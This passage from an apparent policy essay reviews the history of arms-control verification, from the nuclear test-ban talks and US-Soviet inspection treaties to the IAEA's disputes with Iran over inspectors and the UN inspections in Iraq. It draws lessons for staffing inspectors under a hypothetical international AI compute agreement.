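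The Soviets were angry with the United Nations Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld, over his handling of the war in the Congo, and Tsarapkin cited that episode as a warning against giving one official so much power. That spring the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told the American columnist Walter Lippmann that there were neutral countries but no neutral men. If that is true, a supposedly neutral administrator is really an opponent, and a veto is the only protection. But a veto also protects a state that cheats, because its member can vote no.

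### Why they adopted no formula

Jacobson and Stein doubt that the staffing dispute is why the test ban talks failed. They argue that by mid-1960 the two sides were so close on the control organisation that they would probably have compromised further if both had wanted a treaty. The summit meeting of May 1960 had collapsed, and the sides still disagreed about underground tests, including how many suspicious events they could inspect each year.

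In spring 1961 the Kennedy administration conceded the Soviet bloc as many seats as the Western bloc on the body that would direct the organisation, with four for each and three for uncommitted states. It also gave the nuclear powers a veto over the total budget. The Soviet negotiator, Tsarapkin, accepted the seats and largely ignored the rest. In April President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, John McCloy, concluded in a memorandum quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* that the Soviet negotiators meant "to avoid a prompt conclusion of a Test Ban Agreement". On 30 August the United States proposed that neutrals could make up half of each team inspecting a suspected test site in a nuclear power. That evening the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing.

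In mid-1962 the Western plan still called for 180 posts with international teams, 19 of them in the Soviet Union. Time reported that the Soviets still insisted that only a country's own nationals could inspect it. By that August, research had improved the detection of distant underground explosions enough that Kennedy said the United States could accept posts run by host-country staff under international supervision. This was close to what the Soviets had proposed in 1958, but the United States still insisted on inspecting suspicious sites, and the Soviets dismissed the change as a detail.

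The treaty the two countries signed in Moscow in 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground testing legal. It needed no foreign staff because each side could detect most of the banned tests from outside the other's territory. An AI agreement could avoid its staffing problem in the same way, by limiting only what a rival can see from a distance, such as the size of the largest data centres. But it would then not cover tuning a model for cyberattack, which may be more dangerous.

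### Commissions that decide only by agreement

Jacobson and Stein distinguish "impartial" control, in which outsiders check both parties, from "reciprocal" control, in which the parties check each other. The West had wanted impartial control, while the Soviets had wanted reciprocal control. From 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union used the reciprocal approach.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against missiles, and a companion agreement limiting the missiles themselves. Neither provided for inspectors, so each side would use its own satellites and other remote sensors, and both promised not to interfere with the other's. If a satellite picture looked suspicious, a government could take the matter to the Standing Consultative Commission, a treaty body that met in Geneva at least twice a year.

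Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy and whatever staff it wanted to the commission. Nobody from a third country attended, and neither side could object to the other's appointments. The first American commissioner, Sidney Graybeal, had analysed Soviet missiles for the CIA, and his Soviet counterpart was a general. Security clearances caused no difficulty because each delegate held only his own government's and decided, under its instructions, what to tell the other side. The commission did not vote, so it had no chairman to break ties. It met in private and could publish its proceedings only if both commissioners agreed.

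The later commissions followed the same pattern. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a class of missiles, created the Special Verification Commission. It met at either party's request to resolve compliance questions and agree on improvements to the treaty. New START, the 2010 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, set up the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which was supposed to meet at least twice a year.

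This was enough to clear up misunderstandings. In 1973 the United States noticed new Soviet silos that might have been for extra missiles. The Soviets explained in the commission that the silos were for launch-control equipment, and American intelligence eventually agreed. The Soviets complained that shelters the US Air Force had put over missile silos during construction hid them from satellites, and the Americans later changed the shelters. In 1975 the Americans objected to the Soviets' use of an air-defence radar during missile tests, and the Soviets soon stopped. In each case the accused government could answer or change course without admitting anything in public.

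### The Krasnoyarsk radar

A harder case arose in 1983, when American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty let each side build new radars to warn of missile attack only on the edge of its territory, facing outwards. A large radar deep inside a country might help to guide interceptors as part of a national missile defence, which the treaty banned. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Siberia.

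The United States raised the radar in the Standing Consultative Commission that autumn. The Soviets replied that it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. The Americans pointed out that it looked like a radar at Pechora, in northern European Russia, which the Soviets had described as an early-warning station. They also pointed out that the disputed radar faced the wrong way for tracking most satellites.

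At that point the commission could do nothing more. It could not send anyone to the site, call for the designs, question the engineers or ask outside experts for an opinion, and it could not record a finding against the Soviet Union without Soviet consent. Yet the technical question was fairly narrow. Three neutral radar engineers with the plans of both stations could probably have settled it in weeks, as the naval experts in the Corfu Channel case did with the question put to them.

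The dispute instead went on in public. The Reagan administration called the radar a violation in its reports to Congress, and the Soviets complained in return about American radars in Greenland and Britain. In September 1987 Moscow let three members of the US House of Representatives and a group of experts visit the unfinished radar. The visitors thought it poorly suited to managing a battle against incoming missiles and said that, while unfinished, it did not yet violate the treaty. The administration disagreed. The visit added facts, but Moscow had chosen when to allow it, and the visitors had no authority to settle the dispute.

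The case ended because Soviet policy changed. The United States refused to conclude a new treaty on long-range weapons while the radar stood, and Mikhail Gorbachev's government wanted that treaty. In September 1989 the Soviets agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. The next month Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar had been a plain violation, and that the country's leaders had taken time to learn the whole truth about it. If so, the Soviet delegates in Geneva may have believed some of what they said.

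Six years passed between the complaint and the admission. A radar can still be dismantled after that long, but AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, so a six-year dispute would outlast at least three generations of models. State B could have copied, used and replaced the disputed model long before its delegates admitted anything.

### Inspectors from the other side

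The INF Treaty added on-site inspectors. Under its inspection protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, every inspector had to be a citizen of the inspecting party. Each side submitted three lists of up to 200 names, one each for short-notice inspectors, resident inspectors and aircrew, and the other side had twenty days to respond. It could reject a proposed resident inspector as unacceptable without giving a reason. It had to report its agreement to each proposed short-notice inspector, and the protocol set out no grounds for withholding that agreement.

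After accepting an inspector, a state could still demand that person's removal if it determined that they had broken the inspection rules, had ever committed a crime on its territory or had been expelled from it. The other side then had to take the name off its list of inspectors at once and bring the person home. The accusing state made that determination alone, so it could abuse the rule.

Later treaties limited the grounds for refusing inspectors. START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, allowed a state to object to a short-notice inspector only if the person was under indictment for a crime on the inspected state's territory, had been convicted in a criminal prosecution or had been expelled, according to the text the Federation of American Scientists publishes. It still let a state refuse any resident monitor it found unacceptable. The International Panel on Fissile Materials'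 *New START ABA*, an article-by-article analysis of the 2010 treaty, shows that New START kept those grounds for inspectors and added one, for people previously removed from the inspector list at the objecting state's request for breaking the rules.

| Treaty | Names on the lists | Objections to short-notice inspectors | Objections to resident inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF (1987) | 200 on each list | Each name needs agreement within 20 days; no grounds specified | Any reason |
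| START I (1991) | 400 inspectors, 300 monitors | Indictment, conviction or expulsion | Any reason |
| New START (2010) | 300 inspectors | Indictment, conviction, expulsion or earlier removal for breaking the rules | No resident inspectors |

The long lists, with 300 names each, made it hard to block inspections by objecting to individuals. New START allowed 18 inspections a year with at most ten inspectors on a team, so each side needed no more than 180 people a year, even if nobody travelled twice. A state would have had to find grounds to reject more than 120 people before the other side ran short. Few AI agreements could rely on such a large surplus of qualified people. If only a few dozen people from State A could judge how efficiently a large cluster ran, State B might stop the work by rejecting ten of them.

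New START inspectors had immunities while in the host country, and these also covered their papers and correspondence. Immunity for official acts continued after they went home, as it does for diplomats. In return, inspectors had to obey local law, talk to site staff only through their escorts, and let their hosts take any photographs. They could publish what they had learned only if both governments consented, whereas the INF Treaty required consent only from the inspector's own government.

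None of these rules stopped an inspector from telling everything to his own government, which was the purpose of sending him. The inspected state protected itself by limiting what he could see. An INF inspector could measure a missile but examine it only from the outside, and he could not enter a building or open a container too small to hold one. If something remained unclear, the hosts photographed it and both teams attached the picture to their report. Inspectors recorded facts and left governments to argue about their meaning. A photograph in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan 2019) shows an American navy captain and a Soviet colonel in May 1991, signing the same report on the destruction of the last of 654 SS-20 missiles.

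Both sides used these rights heavily. The US government's International Information Programs counted 851 American inspections over thirteen years and 540 by the Soviet Union and its successor states. At the start, the Soviet Union had declared 133 sites and the United States only 31, so the agreement did not depend on both sides opening the same number of sites.

### Living at the factory gate

From 1988 to 2001, each side also kept up to thirty inspectors at one of the other's missile factories. The Americans went to Votkinsk, near the Urals, where the Soviets had assembled the SS-20, and the Soviets went to the Hercules plant in Utah, which had made motors for the American Pershing II. Lifflander (2012), in *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*, recalls that Votkinsk was closed to foreigners when the Americans arrived under the treaty. In Utah, the Soviets checked every departing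 vehicle that was long enough to carry a banned missile.

The residents could travel up to 50 kilometres from the site for leisure, but only with their hosts' permission and with an escort if the hosts wanted one. Their own government paid for their food and lodging. They worked mainly at the exits, where they had to know whether a vehicle could hold a forbidden missile but not how the factory built the permitted ones. Even so, both governments kept the right to refuse any resident without explanation, presumably because someone who stays for months can learn far more than someone who stays a day or two.

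State A could post monitors at the gate of B's data centre in the same way, to count chips going in and out. Both sides could check that count, and it would take the place of secret information. In the invented dispute, the panel needed the logs because B had enough chips to break the computing limit if they ran efficiently. But 38,500 of the same chips could not exceed the limit in 90 days, even at top speed. If the agreement capped both the number of chips and the length of a run, gate monitors could verify most of the agreement without learning the developer's methods. However, they would not learn what the chips were computing, and B could train part of a model there and finish it elsewhere.

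### How the inspections stopped

The INF Treaty remained in force for eighteen years after its inspections ended, then collapsed in a dispute over a missile that inspectors no longer had the right to look for. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. The Special Verification Commission met about the accusation in 2016 and 2017 but did not resolve the dispute, because Russia denied the charge and the commission had no more power than its predecessor had in the Krasnoyarsk dispute. Both countries suspended the treaty in February 2019, and it lapsed on 2 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

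New START's inspectors had made 328 visits by March 2020, when the two governments paused inspections because of the Covid-19 pandemic. The visits never resumed. In August 2022, during its war in Ukraine, Russia exempted all its sites from inspection, complaining that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States on equal terms. It relied on a clause that let a party exempt a site temporarily in exceptional circumstances, so it did not need to reject any inspectors. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' document, the negotiators had meant that clause for rare events such as a natural disaster at a base.

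The commission failed at about the same time. Russia called off its Cairo meeting shortly before it was due to begin in late November 2022. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The New START Agreement* (2017), a fact sheet since updated, dates the American finding of a Russian breach to 31 January 2023 and President Vladimir Putin's suspension of the treaty to 21 February. In June the United States revoked the visas of Russia's inspectors as a countermeasure. Neither side could have emptied the lists by objecting to names, but the lists became useless within a few months once the governments no longer wanted inspections.

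Russia said it would keep to New START's limits on weapons, and in September 2025 Putin offered to do so for another year if the United States did the same. The offer did not include inspections, and the United States had not formally accepted it when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That day, President Donald Trump called for a new and improved treaty instead of an extension. The two countries had signed no replacement, so the treaty's inspection rights and commission ended when it expired.

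## IAEA inspectors: how states accept and reject them

Unlike American and Soviet inspectors, who worked for the governments that sent them, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) work for the agency itself. They visit nuclear plants to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons, a system known as safeguards. Each state decides which inspectors it will admit, and Iran has used that power more than once to remove those who knew its plants well.

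### What stands in for a clearance

IAEA inspectors hold no clearance that the inspected state would recognise, so the agency relies on their status as international civil servants. Under its statute, staff may not seek or take instructions from anyone outside the agency, and they must not disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn on the job. Member states promise in return not to try to influence them. Competence and integrity are the main tests in hiring under the statute and, subject to those, the agency should recruit staff from as many parts of the world as possible.

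The agency itself also has a duty of confidentiality under the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, the template for its agreements with states that have renounced nuclear weapons under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. It may share specific information about a state only with its Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states, and with staff who need it for their duties, a restriction similar to the American need-to-know rule. A state can also ask inspectors to read its most sensitive design documents on its own premises, so that the papers never leave the country. The state's officials may accompany the inspectors, who may not operate any of the plant's equipment.

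These promises are hard to enforce. The agency can dismiss an inspector who leaks, but it has no courts or police. The inspected state would also struggle to prosecute. In the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974), Iran granted inspectors the agency's usual immunities, so it would normally need the director general to lift them before it could try an inspector for an official act. A state's main recourse against an inspector it distrusts is to keep that person out.

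Designation therefore serves much of the same purpose as a security clearance. State A's vetting is of no use to State B, but under a system like the IAEA's, B would not need it. B would receive each name in advance, make its own inquiries and reject the person if it objected to what it found.

### From a name to an inspector

The agency's statute requires it only to consult a state before choosing inspectors for it. The model agreement gives the state more power, because the agency must obtain its consent. The procedure has five steps:

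1. The director general writes to the state with the official's name, qualifications, nationality, grade and any other relevant particulars.
2. The state has 30 days to reply.
3. If the state accepts, the director general may designate the official as an inspector for that state.
4. If the state refuses, or objects at any later time, the agency must propose someone else.
5. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the Board "with a view to appropriate action".

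The state never has to give a reason for refusing an inspector. The agreement also leaves "appropriate action" undefined, so the remedy for too many refusals depends on what a majority of the Board is willing to do.

A state can also stall, because the model agreement requires its consent. A government that ignores the director general's letter can keep a proposed inspector out for as long as it likes. Under the Additional Protocol, a 1997 supplement that gives inspectors wider access, silence instead counts as acceptance. The agency notifies the state that the Board has approved an official as an inspector, and the state has three months to reject the person. If it doesn't, it must issue a visa within one month of a request, valid for at least a year and for repeated visits. The state can still object later.

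More than 140 states have brought the Additional Protocol into force, but Iran has not. It applied the protocol voluntarily from 2003 to 2006 and provisionally from 2016 until February 2021, so the older rules governed Iran's largest recent removal of inspectors.

### Iran's refusals in 2007 and 2010

In January 2007, Iran barred 38 IAEA inspectors in response to the first United Nations Security Council sanctions on its nuclear programme, which the Council's member governments had imposed a month earlier. The agency replied that it still had enough people to carry out its inspections.

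In June 2010 Iran barred two inspectors, accusing them of giving false information about equipment missing from a Tehran laboratory and of disclosing it too early. The IAEA stood by them. That September it complained that Iran's repeated objections to inspectors with experience of its facilities were hampering inspections.

The second case involved only two people, but it is more worrying than the first for anyone designing an expert panel. If inspectors lose access to a country over one report, colleagues who hope to keep working there have a reason to word the next one gently. An engineer on a standing AI panel would face the same temptation whenever the evidence pointed towards a state that could remove them.

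### September 2023

World Nuclear News' *Iran withdraws further IAEA inspector designations* reports that on 14 September 2023 Britain, France and Germany announced they would keep sanctions they were due to lift that October under a 2015 nuclear deal. The same week, more than sixty IAEA members criticised Iran for failing to cooperate. On 16 September Iran wrote to the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, to withdraw the designation of several inspectors.

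Grossi (2023) reported in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* that Iran had removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country. Those removed included experts with unique knowledge of enrichment, the process that makes uranium usable as reactor fuel or, if taken far enough, in a bomb. He acknowledged that the safeguards agreement formally permitted the step, but condemned it as "disproportionate and unprecedented". Iran had turned away many more inspectors in 2007, so "unprecedented" better describes which inspectors it removed than how many.

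Neither side published the inspectors' names. A diplomat quoted by VOA said there were eight, including French and German citizens. The Iranian news agency Tasnim gave the same two nationalities in *IAEA Inspectors Whose Designation Was Withdrawn by Iran Are French, German*. In that article, Iran's foreign ministry complained that the three European governments and the United States had abused the IAEA's Board for political purposes.

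In October, Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, gave the press two reasons for removing the inspectors. He said they came from three European countries with a record of "harsh political behaviors", a remark quoted in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023). He also accused the inspectors of having "politically oriented agendas", according to *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate* (Davenport, 2023). Only the second reason concerns the inspectors themselves. If the first was the real reason, Iran would have removed them however fairly they had worked.

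Grossi called it "extreme and unjustified" to hold inspectors responsible for what their governments had said, because this would make the agency's technical work depend on other countries' politics. On 31 October he wrote to Eslami that the removals risked impeding inspections, which is the condition for referring refusals to the Board. Eslami replied on 15 November that this claim had no legal basis, but said he was "exploring possibilities" to meet Grossi's request.

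Iran set out its full defence a week later in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023). It argued that it had a sovereign right to object to any inspector at any time, and that using this right did not affect the agency's ability to inspect. It still accepted 119 inspectors and had approved eight new ones on 30 October.

The agency's Board took no action that November. In June 2024 it passed a resolution, quoted in a later IAEA report (2024), calling on Iran to reverse the withdrawals. Iran had not done so by November 2024, when it offered to consider accepting four additional experienced inspectors. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2024), Britain, France, Germany and the United States objected that Iran had made many such promises of future talks.

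### How a long list can lose its experts

Iran's figures are consistent with Grossi's. If eight inspectors made up about a third of the core group, that group had roughly 24 members, while the full list had about 120, of which eight is only six or seven percent. Iran also accepted eight new inspectors, so the list may have ended up no shorter, but VOA later reported that Iran had barred most of the agency's top enrichment experts on the Iran team.

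The designation procedure makes it easy for a state to identify the inspectors it has most reason to fear. To reassure the state, the director general's letter sets out each candidate's qualifications and grade, but the state can also use these details to decide whom to reject. After a few years of visits, it also knows which inspectors ask awkward questions. A diplomat quoted by SpaceWar valued the removed inspectors for their "rare expertise and knowledge of the locations", and a replacement can gain that knowledge of the locations only by visiting them.

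Suppose State B accepts 120 inspectors for an AI agreement, and 24 of them can work out from a training log how efficiently a cluster of chips ran. Each January, B removes eight of these experts and accepts eight newcomers, who need three years to learn the skill. The number of experts falls to 16 in the first January, 8 in the second and none in the third, although the list still has 120 names. When the first newcomers finish their training a year later, B can remove them too.

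B would never have to deny anyone access. It could answer each complaint as Iran did, by pointing to the number of inspectors it still accepted. The Board of such an agency would have to find that the loss of a particular skill impeded inspections, which is harder to judge than whether a state blocked entry to a site, and B's friends on the Board could reasonably ask for proof.

The harm the 2023 removals did to inspections is hard to measure, but routine counting continued. By the time of the first attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, most of the way to weapons grade. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). This supports Iran's claim, at least for work that follows a fixed procedure.

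Experience probably matters more for noticing what a state has not declared. In January 2023, inspectors on an unannounced visit to Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow found that Iran had changed the connections between two groups of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, without telling the agency. No one knows how many such changes a less experienced team would miss. An AI inspectorate that lost its best engineers could still count chips at the gate, but it might not be able to tell whether B's cluster had run at 35 or 40 percent of top speed.

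### Papers from Fordow and the 2025 strikes

The next removal followed a mistake at Fordow. At the end of an inspection on 14 May 2025, inspectors took some pages describing the plant's interior to Vienna instead of returning them to the agency's office at the site. The agency returned the pages on 26 May and told Iran that it regretted the oversight. On 14 August Iran objected to the continued designation of the two inspectors involved. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) calls the objection unjustified, because nobody had breached confidentiality and the pages contained nothing that compromised the plant's security.

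Between those dates Israel had attacked Iran's nuclear sites and the United States had bombed Fordow. There is no evidence that the papers helped either country. But a government whose underground plant has just been bombed will not easily believe that a description of its interior was harmless. An AI panel could expect the same reaction if a member took a few pages of training logs from a developer's premises, even by accident.

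Of Iran's four sets of objections, this one came closest to a ground in New START, the treaty between the United States and Russia that let either side remove an inspector for breaking the inspection rules. Iran made a similar accusation of misconduct in 2010. Under rules like New START's, Iran would have had much more trouble justifying the removals of 2007 and 2023, when it complained mainly about foreign governments.

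The agency stopped all inspections in Iran when the bombing began on 13 June 2025, regardless of which inspectors were on the list. By the end of the month it had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. Inspectors returned in late August to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which the attacks had not damaged. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on new procedures in Cairo. Inspectors then visited many of the other undamaged facilities, Grossi told the Board in November (IAEA, 2025).

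The recovery was short. On 20 November 2025 the Board adopted a resolution demanding regular reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. When inspectors resumed work in June 2026, they could visit only the power plant at Bushehr, out of the 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location that Iran has declared to the agency.

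That month the two sides disagreed about whether Iran had promised to let the inspectors back. The American vice president, JD Vance, announced on 22 June that Iran would readmit them. The next day Iran's foreign ministry denied any plan for inspections at the bombed sites, according to Naharnet's *Iran says UN watchdog will not be allowed to inspect* (2026). Later that week Grossi maintained that a deal with Iran gave his inspectors access, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026), although an Iranian deputy foreign minister had just said there were no plans to grant it.

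In August Eslami said inspectors could not enter damaged sites until a protocol for wartime inspections was approved, according to PressTV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). In September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, the first such referral in twenty years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Inspectors visited Bushehr again that month but no other facility. By mid-November Iran had also declined talks on resuming inspections, citing the security situation, as reported in News.at's *Iran lehnt Vorschlag für Gespräche zu Atominspektionen ab* (2026).

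### A rival on the Board

In its latest objection, a November 2026 statement to member states, Iran argued that the United States, as a member of the Board, would inevitably learn what inspectors found, and that nobody could guarantee it would not use the information "for further attacks". The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* quotes the statement.

The argument is self-serving, because Iran also benefits from keeping its uranium out of sight. The four Western powers at the November meeting accused it of stonewalling and said that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out. But Iran is right about how the agency works. The confidentiality rule allows the director general to give the Board specific information about a state when the agency's work requires it, and the United States sits on the Board. Details also leak. In November 2023 the news agency AFP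 quoted a confidential IAEA report on the day it was dated, eight days before the Board released it.

Replacing the inspectors with Swiss or Brazilian ones would not change this. A neutral AI panel would have the same problem if it reported to a council that included State A, since State B would have to assume that A could read whatever the council received. The drafters could have the panel keep its full notes and send the council only a short finding, such as a range for the number of operations. The council would then have to trust the panel more, because it could not check the reasoning.

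### Would states admit inspectors they could not refuse?

The argument for letting states refuse inspectors without giving a reason is that they would not admit inspectors otherwise, although Iran's conduct makes the rule look like a drafting error. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted narrow grounds for refusing short-notice inspectors partly because each wanted to send its own inspectors to the other. Iran does not send inspectors to the United States through the IAEA. A state under safeguards admits foreigners to its most sensitive plants, often for decades, and the most it can get from a visit is a clean report, so it has less reason to give up control over who comes.

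A duty to give reasons would also cause trouble for honest states. Suppose B's counterintelligence service learns from an informer that an inspector is secretly working for A. Proving this to a board on which A sits may expose the informer. A right to refuse the inspector without explanation lets B protect its secrets and its source. States have reason to fear such spying, because some UN inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s worked closely with Western intelligence services.

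The argument shows why a state needs to be able to refuse some people without explanation, but not why it needs unlimited refusals. A government that finds two spies on a list of 120 doesn't need to remove eight people of the same few nationalities, and an agreement could allow each state a fixed number of unexplained refusals. Many states have already accepted some limit on this right by joining the Additional Protocol, under which they must object within three months or accept the inspector. Some inspectorates have worked without states having the right at all. The European Atomic Energy Community, which runs its own nuclear inspections in the European Union, only has to consult a member state before an inspector's first assignment there, and Iraq had no right to refuse the UN's inspectors. Neither case shows whether rivals would accept such inspectors by choice, because EU members already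 share laws and a court, and the Security Council imposed inspections on Iraq after it lost a war. It remains a plausible guess that rivals would not.

Tighter rules on refusing inspectors would have done little for the agency since June 2025. Iran objected to two inspectors that August, but it closed its damaged plants to all inspectors, including those it still accepted, much as Russia had closed its sites under New START. Rules on designation can protect an inspectorate only when the government wants to appear cooperative.

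### The chemical weapons rules

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The convention's Verification Annex also lets a state reject inspectors without giving a reason, but limits when it can do so. The organisation sends each state the names, nationalities, ranks and qualifications of its proposed inspectors. Each person on the list becomes an inspector for that state unless the state rejects them in writing within 30 days of acknowledging the list.

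A state may object to an inspector later, with or without a reason, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once the organisation has notified the state of an inspection, the state cannot remove anyone from the team for that visit. The IAEA's model agreement has no such rule. The agency's notice of a routine inspection normally names the inspectors, and the state may object to an inspector "at any other time". In principle, a state could read the notice and then reject an inspector named in it, although the agency can also carry out some inspections unannounced.

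| | IAEA model agreement | IAEA Additional Protocol | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond to a proposed inspector | 30 days | Three months | 30 days after acknowledging the list |
| Effect of silence | No designation | Acceptance | Acceptance |
| Reason required for a refusal | No | No | No |
| Later objection | At any time | At any time | Takes effect after 30 days and cannot change a team already named for an inspection |
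| Body that considers excessive refusals | Board of Governors | Board of Governors | Executive Council |

Under the convention, a state must also accept enough inspectors for the organisation to rotate them, and the director-general refers the matter to the organisation's Executive Council if refusals hamper its work. These rules help against a state that rejects nearly everyone, but a patient state could still remove the best chemists between inspections, because the annex does not give the organisation a right to keep particular inspectors.

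The convention has stricter nationality rules for challenge inspections, in which one state accuses another of a breach and inspectors go to the suspected site at short notice. The director-general chooses the team from inspectors whom the accused state has already accepted for this purpose. No national of either state may serve on it. The accusing state may send an observer, and if the accused state turns the observer away, the team must record that in its report.

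The convention bars an accuser's citizens from inspecting the accused state, so Iran's suspicion of inspectors from hostile countries in 2023 was not absurd in itself. But the convention also bars the accused state's own citizens, and both exclusions apply only to the team for that one inspection. Everyone knows the rule in advance, so the organisation can train other people. Iran chose whom to exclude after the political quarrel had begun, and the exclusion covered routine visits for years afterwards.

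No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the rule has hardly been tested. It would also restrict an AI inspectorate far more than a chemical one. Competent chemists live in dozens of countries, but most of the people who have trained the largest models work in the United States and China. If the United States accused China of breaking an AI agreement, the rule would exclude citizens of both. The inspectorate would have to hire engineers from other countries and give them experience of large clusters years before the first accusation, and both governments would have to let them practise on American and Chinese machines.

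## Weapons inspectors in Iraq: experts lent by governments and experts hired by the UN

After a coalition led by the United States defeated Iraq in 1991, the ceasefire required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and the UN Security Council sent inspectors to check that it did. Iraq could not refuse any of the inspectors, so the Council could staff the work as it liked. At first it used the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which borrowed experts from governments. In December 1999 it replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which hired its own. A special IAEA team dealt with nuclear weapons throughout.

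### Why UNSCOM borrowed its experts

According to UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, governments lent and paid almost all of UNSCOM's staff. UNSCOM started work within weeks of its creation and without an approved budget, so free staff were hard to turn down. It also needed people who had made chemical or biological weapons in bulk, and very few states had such people. Many governments sent their best experts at first and less experienced ones later. Chief inspectors got three days of training in Bahrain, and everyone else learned on the job.

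The IAEA could account for declared uranium, but it had no experts on centrifuges and almost none on bombs. Kelley (2023), an American weapons engineer who twice helped to run the nuclear inspections, describes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* how governments filled the gap. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands sent centrifuge specialists who had followed Iraq's purchases for years and were looking for machines with particular serial numbers. In the first inspections, nearly all the Americans came from the intelligence units of the US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. Western intelligence officers briefed inspectors in Bahrain on their way into Iraq and questioned them on their way out.

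In September 1991 an inspection team that was about 90 percent American used US intelligence to choose two office buildings, raided them and found reports describing Iraq's bomb programme. The Iraqis held the team in a car park for several days because it refused to return the documents it had seized. Kelley thinks the nuclear team would almost certainly have missed Iraq's enrichment plants without American specialists and satellite pictures.

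UNSCOM also did well with the other weapons. A Security Council review chaired by the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim credited it with accounting for 817 of Iraq's 819 imported long-range missiles (Amorim, 1999, *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*). UNSCOM had also confirmed the destruction of more than 88,000 chemical munitions and uncovered a biological weapons programme that Iraq had concealed until 1995.

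### Counting the Americans

On 29 October 1997 Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, told the Security Council that Iraq would no longer deal with Americans working for UNSCOM and wanted them to leave. He claimed that Americans made up 32 percent of its personnel. Inter Press Service quoted him as saying, "This organ should not be dominated by any one nationality". His reason was that the American government, in his view, was hostile to Iraq.

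UNSCOM's chairman, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, gave much lower figures at a press briefing summarised by the United Nations (1997). He counted 180 staff of 35 nationalities in New York, Baghdad and Bahrain, of whom 22 percent were Chilean, 14 percent American and 11 percent British. But UNSCOM also used about 1,000 people a year, many of them on short assignments, and Butler had said at an earlier briefing that he had no idea how many of those were American. The American share therefore depended on whether one counted only the permanent staff or everyone who took part.

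Iraq also complained that Americans held the influential posts, which a count of inspectors by nationality would not show. The IAEA's nuclear team had two deputy leaders, one of whom was always American. According to Kelley, from 1992 that deputy was always on loan from a US nuclear laboratory and belonged to the American intelligence community. In the hypothetical AI dispute, State B would have more reason to fear one State A engineer who chose which training logs to copy than five who carried the equipment.

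On 13 November Iraq ordered the Americans to leave immediately. In response, Butler withdrew nearly all the other inspectors too, leaving a small staff to look after the premises (UNSCOM, *Chronology of Main Events*). According to the White House (1997), Iraq kept Americans out for three weeks.

Butler's response kept Iraq from choosing a more convenient team. It also put pressure on Iraq, because the UN would not lift its economic sanctions until inspectors reported that Iraq had disarmed. The same response would work for an AI inspectorate only if the accused state wanted inspections to continue. If State B faced no sanctions, it might want all the inspectors to leave.

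Iraq also objected to inspections of its presidential sites, which included Saddam Hussein's palaces. In February 1998 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, signed an agreement with Aziz under which senior diplomats would accompany the UNSCOM and IAEA experts at eight of these sites. The inspectors found none of the weapons factories rumoured to be under the palaces, but the visits were arranged in advance and were unlikely to surprise Iraq. The diplomats could not judge technical evidence, but they could watch how the inspectors behaved, which was one of Iraq's complaints. State B could ask for similar observers, who would watch A's engineers at work but not read the logs themselves.

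### What the spying reports established

The inspectors left Iraq on 16 December 1998, just before American and British aircraft began bombing it. Three weeks later, two American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections as cover. *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999) cited American and UN sources who said US agents had eavesdropped on the military units guarding Saddam Hussein. According to the Arms Control Association, the reports also said the information had helped the United States choose targets for the December bombing.

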